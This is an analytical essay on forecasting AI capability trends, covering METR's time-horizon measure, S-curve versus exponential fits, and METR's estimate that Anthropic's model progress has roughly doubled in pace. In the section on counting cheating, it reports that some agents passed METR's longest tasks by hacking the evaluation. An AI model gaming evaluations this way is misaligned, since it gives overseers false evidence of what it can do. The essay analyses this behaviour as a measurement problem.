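Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, which range from a few seconds of work to many hours, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve,

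p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The same formula makes the odds of success (h/t)^β. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The pass rates stay between 0 and 100%, but h can be any length, because the curve may cross 50% beyond the longest task in the suite.

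Horizons for other success rates follow from the same curve. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original suite. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. METR (2026) warns in a January note on the measure's limits that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. If the logistic shape holds that far, GPT-5's 98% horizon was about one minute.

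Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a nearly straight line, with horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised the estimates using a larger task suite (*Time Horizon 1.1*) and found a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole series and 89 days since 2024.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere the relationship is close to METR's. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although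 both are tenfold increases.

Record-setting models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, with a horizon of about 40. The choice of tasks could therefore explain part of the 2024 change of slope in METR's series. It can't explain the fast growth since o1, because those horizons are above 30 minutes, where each doubling takes a larger gain in ability.

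### The case for an S

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. It uses 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fits the curve

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted inflection, where growth in minutes per month peaks, is on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but theirs had its inflection far in the future, so they ruled out a plateau any time soon.

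Ge and colleagues then turn to their two-component model, the product of base-model and reasoning capability, which they write as

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)),

where b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for models that reason. When each component follows its own logistic curve, the base component has its inflection on 21 November 2024, and reasoning has its inflection on 6 June 2026.

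They also prove a theorem about the product of k logistic curves whose inflections are evenly spaced in time. Each curve grows exponentially at rate 1 while it is far below its ceiling, so the product grows at rate k while all of them are. As each curve flattens, the product's growth rate falls by 1, until it reaches zero. For two curves with inflections at times 4 and 8, the growth rate is 1.98 at time 0, 1.00 at time 6 and 0.02 at time 12.

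The theorem predicts that the doubling time lengthens with each component that runs out, not that a steady exponential suddenly stops. METR's doubling time, however, has shortened since 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, because its reasoning term only switches on with the first reasoning models, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that the plateau is built into their model by assumption, since the product must have a ceiling if every component has one and no new component arrives.

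These are the paper's errors for each curve, with the square root added. (The squared errors must be in minutes, since a typical error of five hours would exceed every horizon in the data.)

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27.37 | 5.2 |
| Two components, both logistic | 203.69 | 14.3 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18.4 |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 22.6 |
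| Two components, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 53.6 |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted the single logistic curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, and the component models were fitted to the pass rates. All the errors are also measured on the data used to fit the models, and the new models have more parameters than METR's. They call continued exponential growth plausible and aim only to show how fragile the forecasts are.

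### What squaring minutes does to the fit

Whether the fit measures error in minutes or on a logarithmic scale matters more than the paper's caveat suggests. In minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% gives a squared error of 256, while missing a 4-minute horizon by 10% gives 0.16, which is 1,600 times smaller. The curve could put the 4-minute model at 12 minutes, three times too high, and add only 64. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% miss adds about the same error at any horizon.

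Logarithms suit these data better because the errors in a horizon are roughly proportional to its size. An error of five minutes is trivial for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but would be enormous for GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. Recent models may deserve more weight if the trend has changed, but only seven of the 15 models date from October 2024 or later, and by Pesaran and Timmermann's rule of thumb, a curve with three parameters needs at least six to nine points.

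Growth in the time horizon seemed to be slowing when Ge and colleagues fitted their curve, but the evidence came from very few tasks. The record rose from 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a doubling time of almost nine months. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 samples between one and four hours, the range that decided the 2025 results.

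### The ceiling implied by the simple fit

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On the original suite, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in mid-April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in early July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the 6 June inflection, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of the last model in the fit and had already passed that ceiling. METR estimated its horizon at 320 minutes on the larger suite, 11% more than on the original suite, so the original estimate was about 288 minutes. That is 40% above the ceiling on the same tasks, although a single estimate near the top of the suite is uncertain.

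The change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion, to compare it with later models, gives about 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice as long, though the lower end of its 95% interval is also 5.3 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, at least three times the adjusted ceiling.

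The single S-curve forecast failed within weeks. A new logistic curve could still fit all these points, but its ceiling would have to be above 16 hours and its inflection, at half its ceiling, above 8. The record passed 8 hours between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the new inflection would have to be at least six months later than the original one.

### Why early data barely limit the ceiling

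Refitting the S-curve moves its ceiling because a logistic curve starts out almost identical to an exponential. If y = γσ(x), the exponential that it follows at the start is γe^x, and dividing one by the other gives

y/(γe^x) = 1/(1 + e^x) = 1 − σ(x).

The percentage by which the curve falls below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. If the ceiling were 100 hours, a model with a horizon of 5 hours would be 5% below the exponential, and if it were 1,000 hours, the same model would be 0.5% below. No current horizon measurement is precise enough to distinguish these cases.

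Once a bend does seem to appear, small errors have a huge effect on the estimated ceiling. Suppose three models, released at equal intervals, have true horizons of 40, 80 and 160 minutes, but METR measures the third one slightly too low. A logistic curve through the three points then gives these results:

| Measured horizon of the third model | Ceiling | Forecast for the next model |
|---|---|---|
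| 160 minutes | none | 320 minutes |
| 152 minutes (5% low) | 800 minutes | 265 minutes |
| 144 minutes (10% low) | 400 minutes | 223 minutes |
| 128 minutes (20% low) | 200 minutes | 165 minutes |

If the third measurement were too high, no logistic curve would pass through the points, and an analyst might report growth faster than exponential. Including more models would make the fit steadier, but the estimate would still depend mostly on the newest models, which METR measures least precisely.

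We still can't safely assume that growth will stay exponential, because we can't tell from these data whether there is a ceiling, and exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite world. The data do show, however, that a plateau wasn't as close as the single S-curve implied.

### The two-component forecast

The model with separate base and reasoning components needs its own test, because it flattens later. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so results from spring 2026 are little evidence for or against the plateau it predicts.

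A rough estimate puts that plateau below about 11 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes, it reaches about 5.6 hours in early July. The reasoning component is then near its inflection point, so the horizon can at most double again, assuming the base component has nearly levelled off. Adjusting for the new suite could raise the limit to about 17 hours. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reached this region months early, but an estimate of "at least 16 hours" doesn't clearly exceed 17. The forecast was too low for early 2026, as was an exponential with a seven-month doubling time.

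Results from after July are the better test. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added far longer tasks and still found some capabilities improving exponentially. That counts against a general plateau since July, but four months is only about one doubling at the recent pace, so a curve that had just begun to bend would be hard to tell from a straight one.

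The update also contains more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results concern the level of ability, so they don't show whether progress on such tasks is exponential, but they suggest that one curve may not describe both kinds of work.

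### A false acceleration at the top of the suite

When a suite runs out of hard tasks, a time horizon can appear to rise sharply instead of flattening as a percentage score would. If a model completes 80% of 30-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer, METR's formula puts its 50% horizon at 95 hours if the slope β is 1.2 and at 170 hours if β is 0.8. The suite would provide almost no data for determining which is right.

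METR was close to this point by early 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. If a model passes about half of 31 such tasks, chance alone gives the pass rate a standard error of 9 percentage points. With β = 0.8, a 12-hour horizon then has a 95% interval of 5 to 29 hours. METR's interval has the same lower end but a much higher upper end, because few tasks in the suite are long enough to rule out a very long horizon.

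Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and this helped make progress seem to be accelerating. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. A doubling every four months would have taken the record from 6 hours to about 8.5 in those two months, well inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

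In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the record time horizon at the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, but she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). She notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000.

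Errors in human times bend the curve only if the percentage error changes with task length. METR combines several people's times using the geometric mean, and the ordinary average would make them about 25% longer. If every time rose by 25%, every horizon would rise by 25%, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. But if METR's estimates were twice the true time for tasks above eight hours and accurate for shorter ones, the record horizon would appear to jump as models reached those longer tasks.

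The same distinction applies to Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph*. Witkin objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people and that the tasks are unrealistic. For instance, the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of someone's job. They would explain a change of slope only if the tasks became less realistic, or the people less representative, as tasks got longer.

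Changing the suite can also alter the slope. When METR moved to the larger suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore grew by 1.3 to 1.9 doublings, depending on the GPT-4 version, although the models had not changed. An analyst who joined old horizons for early models to new ones for later models would add an artificial acceleration to the curve, even though the new estimates may well be more accurate.

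Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical model. A correction that METR made in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293, and a similar correction would lower the 14.5 hours that Becker mentioned for Opus 4.6 to about 12.

Finally, a horizon depends on how METR counts cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, for example by hacking the evaluation. Suppose a model passes half of all 16-hour tasks, but a fifth of those passes are cheats. With β = 0.8, these are the possible horizons:

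| Treatment of the cheating runs | Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 50% | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 44% | 12 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 9.6 hours |

This assumes that the same change in log-odds applies at every task length. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheats as successes would make the curve too steep, and counting them as failures could hide real gains, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

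### Do other success rates and other tasks show a bend?

One way to avoid the suite's ceiling is to measure the time horizon at a higher success rate. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks run out only at the 50% level and leave plenty of room at 80%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5 on the original suite. If the larger suite also raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by 55%, the increase was about sixfold in seven or eight months, a doubling roughly every three months. Two models are too few to show a smooth exponential, but this increase is hard to reconcile with a curve that passed its inflection point in June 2025.

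Evidence from real work is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Taking the (geometric) middle of each range and applying METR's formula gives:

| | March | October |
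|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's suite, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents improved most on long tasks, so their success rate now falls less steeply with task length, and the gap between the two horizons widened. This calculation uses only two pass rates at each date, and its 80% horizons lie far from both of them.

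Even so, the 80% figure fits a more detailed analysis. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Those extrapolations put today's 80% horizon 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI.

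A constant 33-fold gap wouldn't settle whether growth is exponential, but the gap seems to be widening at 80% success, and that does matter. For an employer who needs reliable results, progress on real research tasks may therefore have been slow in 2026 even while the 50% horizon kept doubling.

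## Did progress at Anthropic speed up again after October 2025?

Naam's figures suggest that progress on OpenAI's real research tasks was slow in 2026. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes from benchmarks that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

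METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount, and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public case depends heavily on a single index.

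### The estimate and how far it moves

That index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 for the older one. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

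Different choices in the analysis can lower the estimate well below that interval. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and the low end is close to no change. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

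The break date matters too, as Anthropic's own earlier estimates show. In April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new line of models above its Opus line, and fitted its index with a break at two different releases:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

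Moving the break by ten weeks more than doubles the ratio. A jump would do this, but a lasting change of slope normally wouldn't. Todd reads Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in the 2.2 months before Mythos Preview, which puts the model about 3.8 months ahead of schedule, or 4.8 points at the old pace. If those 4.8 points were a pure jump and nothing else had changed, a line from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview would rise by about 28 points a year, and a line from Opus 4.6 by about 44. The closer the break is to the jump, the steeper the line. So in April, a ratio of 1.9 was no evidence that progress had become permanently faster.

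### A jump at Mythos or a kink in October?

A jump and a kink look alike at first, but after a one-off jump later models stay a fixed distance above the old trend, whereas after a kink the distance keeps growing. The following table uses an old pace of 15.3 points a year, a new pace of 29 points a year and a jump of 4.8 points. The last column combines the jump with a slope 1.63 times the old one, a combination that dprkay found also fits METR's chart quite well.

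| Date | Kink in October 2025 | Jump at Mythos Preview only | Jump and a steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6.9 points above the old trend | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| July 2026 | 10.3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| October 2026 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

In April the three accounts differ by about 2 points, too little to tell them apart. By October the kink and the simple jump differ by 9 points.

The unreleased models matter because they extend the series well past Mythos Preview, to the dates where a jump and a kink should look different. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. thezvi thinks one could still argue from the public models alone for a step at Mythos and an unchanged rate of progress, but he says that argument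 fails once the internal models are included. dprkay likewise thinks METR's assessment rebuts a jump alone, though not a jump followed by a more modest speed-up.

Anthropic had published a lower figure, a speed-up of 1.7, in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the document describing the company's tests of that model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its estimate was higher because it had data from those newer models, which Anthropic hadn't released. After a kink, new points would raise the fitted slope, as they did here, whereas after a single jump each new point would pull it back down.

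A second jump could also explain Model 4's score. If the score came from another large training run or a single new technique, Anthropic has had two jumps in a year, which look much like a steeper line on a chart with so few models. Forecasters need to distinguish the two to decide whether to expect another gain of this kind.

Unreleased models can also steepen a curve if they are dated differently from released ones. If an analyst plots older models at their release but the newest at the end of training, two months before it would have come out, the last year of the chart contains 14 months of progress. Correcting for this would lower the rate from 29 points a year to about 25, and the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6. The real effect is probably smaller. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about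 three weeks of progress at the new pace.

Mythos may belong at an earlier date, which would favour the jump over a kink. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June. If the model is dated to February, it was about 7 points above the old trend, while a kink in October would have put it fewer than 5 points above by then.

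On balance, the evidence favours a jump followed by some increase in slope. The size of that increase is much less certain than the headline figure of 1.9 implies, because a single line drawn from October 2025 counts the jump as part of the slope.

### Why the public frontier stayed straight

Epoch AI's public index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no second speed-up. This doesn't contradict METR, because the public record follows whichever developer is ahead, and Anthropic wasn't ahead for most of that time.

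| Date | Best public Claude model | ECI | Record holder | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | o1 | 142.7 | 0.9 |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 5.6 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 3.1 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 5.8 |
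| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |

From GPT-5's release in August 2025 to June 2026, Anthropic's best public score rose by 18 points and the public record by 12.5. Anthropic gained the other 5.6 points by closing its gap to the record. It has no gap left to close, so if it stays in the lead and keeps its faster pace, the record will have to rise faster too.

Much of the catching up happened in one step. The gap was about as wide in April 2026 as in August 2025, and it closed when Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. Mythos Preview existed by April, but Epoch AI's list omits it, so the new line appears two months late in the public series.

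A straight line through Anthropic's seven public records from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) rises by 13.2 points a year. A line through the six records from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 rises by 18.9 points a year, 1.4 times as fast. Without Fable 5, the ratio is 1.2. Public scores to September 2026 are therefore consistent with a weak speed-up at Anthropic that depends largely on Fable 5.

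What happened next counts against a pure effect of size. In July, Anthropic released Opus 5, from its older line, and it scored 161.6, less than a point below Fable 5 and 3.9 points above the previous Opus model of eight weeks earlier. If Mythos had done better only because it was bigger, the Opus line shouldn't have caught up in six weeks. (Both scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, and Anthropic may have used the larger model to help train the smaller one.)

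nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, sees a clearer break in the public scores, with Anthropic's slope roughly doubling in late 2025. The commenter's larger point is about who sped up when. The 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, and it showed up in the record because OpenAI then led. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. So the two companies each doubled their pace once, about a year apart, and the frontier never became four times as fast.

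### What could have caused it?

Faster growth in training compute is the easiest explanation to test. METR, which saw Anthropic's own figures, is confident that it didn't cause the acceleration. Public data support this conclusion. Under Ho and colleagues' relation between compute and capability, an extra 13.7 points a year would require the annual growth factor of compute to be about 30 times as large as before, for example ninetyfold instead of threefold. This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as one on Epoch AI's, but that assumption would have to be badly wrong for compute to explain the acceleration.

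The 4.8-point jump at Mythos Preview corresponds, by the same relation, to about 3.3 times as much compute as one would expect for the date. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, speculated that Anthropic had trained the model with about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly on the long-run compute trend for the largest training runs, but Anthropic may have been below that trend before. An unusually large model could explain the jump in April, but not why later models kept moving further from the old line.

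Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI assistance causes most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%, though METR calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, then without that help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

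The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution has grown over time. If AI accounted for 20% of the extra speed at first and 80% a year later, while the total stayed at 13.7 points a year, the contribution from other causes must have fallen from 11 points a year to under 3, at just the rate needed to keep the line straight. A simpler explanation is that the line isn't straight. Human advances may have produced a jump in late 2025 or early 2026, and AI assistance may then have steepened the slope. METR says one reason its estimate could be too low is that there are signs some growth rates have risen further recently.

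Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview fits this sequence. In April, after interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said the models available at the time hadn't helped significantly. It couldn't publish the details, so outsiders can't check this either.

Most of the published evidence for AI assistance comes from staff's accounts of their own work. Employees who used the most capable internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026)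 criticised a similar survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

Even if the survey answers were accurate, they would leave a wide range of possible speed-ups, because nobody knows how much faster research becomes when each researcher works faster. Researchers still have to wait for computing time to try new ideas. In April, staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Greenblatt converted the same fourfold gain into 1.75 times faster progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a twelvefold gain gives a speed-up of 1.6 by Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 by Greenblatt's. METR's 1.9 is between these, so the surveys are consistent with AI as the main cause, but they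 would also have been consistent with quite different speed-ups.

nostalgebraist proposes another cause. Perhaps Anthropic's break is the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of that time weren't good enough. The two breaks are also of similar size, so a common cause is a natural guess.

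Public scores only partly fit this account. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points above the company's previous best, from four months earlier, so the jump from reasoning seems to have come well before October 2025. Over the next seven months, though, Anthropic's best score rose by less than 9 points a year. nostalgebraist's explanation could still be right if Anthropic added reasoning early but didn't scale up reasoning training until late 2025.

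If coding agents speed up research this much, other developers with agents of similar quality should speed up at about the same time. The public frontier stayed straight up to September 2026, which counts against that, although it excludes models that OpenAI and Google had trained but not released. If Anthropic was merely late, it should gain only once, and its pace should then settle near a new constant.

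The evidence that something changed is considerably stronger than the evidence about why. The change appears in benchmark scores, though only weakly in public ones. METR has confidently ruled out one possible cause, but its 80% figure is a judgement based largely on material the public can't see.

### Could the baseline or the benchmarks mislead?

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

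A slow baseline raises the ratio even if nothing unusual has happened since. Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, while the record among all developers rose by 14.8. If the baseline were the all-developer pace, METR's ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. The slow baseline therefore explains some of the acceleration, but probably not most of it.

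The choice of benchmarks is harder to correct for. Anthropic selects the internal tests in its index, and its researchers naturally work on the skills those tests measure. If they paid more attention to those tests from late 2025 on, AECI would rise faster without a matching gain elsewhere. Ramez Naam tried to put Mythos Preview on the public scale, where it looked roughly on trend. But as a commenter on Todd's post pointed out, Naam had converted Anthropic's own data points, so his chart doesn't independently check them.

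Naam's estimates come from real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, so they can't refute a finding about Anthropic. They are more useful as a warning about what a benchmark index leaves out, and they make it risky to assume that progress twice as fast on well-specified tasks is twice as fast on everything. METR is unsure how the acceleration carries over to broader and less well-specified work, but it also notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

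METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, but the public version redacts most of the evidence behind its main conclusions. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. NDTV also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted figures would strengthen or weaken the case for an acceleration.

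### How Anthropic has responded

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends them, saying the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

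Anthropic's scaling policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold, so it matters to the company whether the true figure is above or below 2. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, but its uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

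METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model didn't trigger its threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that nobody could be confident of this after METR's report. The two assessments concern different models, since he links METR's estimate to Model 4 and describes Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. But thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability, so the difference is only a limited defense of Anthropic's decision.

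McCandlish also promised that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish a report with its own analysis of its speed, including where the company stands against its scaling policy. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on slowing down AI development. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei writes in it that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. Anthropic will start pretraining its next model in January, at least six weeks late, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable.

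These delays will make the next part of the curve harder to interpret. At 29 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 3.3 points, so if Anthropic's scores fall that far below the new trend in 2027, the postponed training run alone could explain the gap.
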